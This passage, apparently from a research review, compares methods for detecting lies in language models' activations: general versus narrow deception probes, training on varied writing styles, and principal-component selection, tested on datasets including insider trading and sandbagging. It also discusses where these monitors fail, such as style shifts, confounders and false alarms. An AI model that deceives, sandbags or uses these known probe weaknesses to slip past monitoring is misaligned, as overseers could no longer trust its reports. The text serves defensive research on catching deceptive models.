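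On Cooney and colleagues' models, with the reasoning included, the axial probe scored 0.94 and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.75. Much of this 0.19 improvement came from the axial probe's design, because single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS had medians of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The training data and all other differences between the studies can therefore account for at most 0.11 of the improvement, and for none of it if the comparison uses the worst layer.

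### The case for several narrow probes

Natarajan and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson. They argue that deception takes too many forms for one probe, and that builders should choose training pairs to match the kind they are worried about. Because the wording of the instructions had mattered more than anything else they varied, they wrote pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and dishonesty under pressure. This approach requires builders to know in advance what kind of deception to expect, and it does not address a confounder that the instructions introduce.

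They tested the probes on ten datasets, using Gemma 2 9B. The usual honest and dishonest instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe for general use raised this to 0.721, and using the best of the 16 targeted probes for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

The larger gain depends on choosing each winning probe by its score on the test data. If 16 equally good probes had measured AUROCs that differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best would still score about 0.09 above their average. The researchers chose the general probe more fairly, on 150 separate examples, but these came from only three of the ten datasets. The gains of 0.032 and 0.108 are therefore not a fair comparison of general and targeted probes.

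Natarajan and colleagues call the higher figure a ceiling. In one of two checks on it, they split each dataset in half at random, picked the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are not just noise. But an operator would need labelled lies from the same setting to choose a probe this way.

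For the second check, they instructed the model to produce each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe ranked among the best three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with three expected by chance, and it beat the probe trained with the usual instructions in 12. Like the training data, these test examples came from instructions to deceive, though worded differently, so they are weaker evidence about spontaneous lies. Many of the probes gave similar scores, which suggests fewer than 16 distinct signals.

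An operator who doesn't know which kind of lie to expect might run all 16 probes. If each had a 1% false-positive rate and their errors were independent, about 15% of honest replies would trigger at least one alarm. Keeping the combined rate near 1% would require a rate of about 0.06% for each probe, which would lower recall. Probes with similar scores would share many false alarms, so the combined rate would rise less, but running several of them would also add less benefit.

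The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the general probe that performed poorly was trained on one pair of instructions and about 200 simple facts, not on anything like FIBS. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite the evidence that deception takes many forms as a reason for richer data and more flexible probes. A general probe seems the better default for an operator with no particular threat in mind, while a narrow one makes sense when the operator has labelled examples of a specific threat and can test whether the narrow probe detects it better.

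### Training on varied styles

If a builder suspects that a probe is relying on writing style, they can vary the style of the training data without collecting new kinds of lies. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models of four sizes. The probes' AUROCs were at least 0.998 on plain text but collapsed when the style changed. Training on several styles restored the mean AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles that were not in the training data.

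According to a summary on the site Paper Notes, the paper used eight styles, such as pirate speech, slang and sarcasm, with four for training and the others for testing. For the largest model, the mean AUROC was 0.485 before the change and 0.983 after it. Plain-text scores would not have revealed the problem, because the largest model scored best on plain text and worst on altered styles.

The success on unseen styles is encouraging because nobody had to anticipate each one. But someone had to identify style as the problem, and a new style is still the same sort of change as those in training. The labels came from system prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive, according to the summary, and 29% to 41% of the factual answers labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive. Varying the style does not separate being told to deceive from actually deceiving. Probes also transferred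 poorly between kinds of deception, and Kumar found that the choice of layer did not explain the failure.

### Keeping only the components that transfer

Researchers can also keep the examples and restrict what a probe can learn from them. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, do this with principal components, which are directions in the activations ordered by how much the data vary along them. They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play and tested them on three other datasets. An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading, 0.874 on a follow-up question about the same conduct, and 0.606 on sandbagging.

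They first chose components with a greedy search, which started with none and repeatedly added whichever of the top 100 most improved the AUROC on the target dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. With 8 to 15 components, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. The role-play data could therefore support a much better probe, but finding it required labelled examples from the target dataset, which a builder who needs the method may not have.

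A second method used no target data. For each component, a language model read the eight role-play examples that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest, described the difference, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely that difference was to hold in other settings. No component scored above 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. With these components, the AUROC was 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the greedy search, and 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25%. On the follow-up question, the ordinary probe was already close to the ceiling.

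The choice of components mattered, since the 19 components with the most variation did much worse on the two harder datasets. But the method assumes that a language model can recognise a confounder from a few examples. The model might reject a component that detects theatrical wording and keep one that detects obedience, because obedience sounds like a more general idea. The sandbagging result needs particular caution, because the source of a question in that dataset is almost enough to predict the label, so the greedy search may have picked components that detect the question's subject. The experiments also cover only one model and one training dataset.

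### Why Hopkins and colleagues' detectors stopped improving

Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned text detectors transferred poorly, and adding more datasets did not fix this. The experiments give little support to variety as the explanation for FIBS's better results, since adding families at a fixed size barely helped.

The FIBS probes were still improving slightly with more data at 153,000 transcripts, while the fine-tuned detectors in the other study levelled off early. One plausible reason, though this is conjecture, is that FIBS often pairs the same kind of context with both labels, whereas in the other study's data the label could often be predicted from the pressure on the model. Training probes on a version of FIBS without the crossed examples would test this.

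Clearer labels may also have helped. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, a hint in the prompt leads a model to change its answer to a multiple-choice question, much as the star does in Hopkins and colleagues' data. The axial probe came close to a perfect AUROC on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, but the researchers had kept only questions that the model answered the same way all ten times without the hint. This removed the unsure answers that had made the earlier labels doubtful. In another test, on politically sensitive questions, the researchers left out 81% to 92% of each model's answers because a judge did not find them clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

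Access to activations could be another reason, but Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with prompted text monitors, not with text classifiers trained on FIBS. Training probes and text classifiers on both datasets, and testing them on the same new lies, would separate the effect of the data from the effect of the activations.
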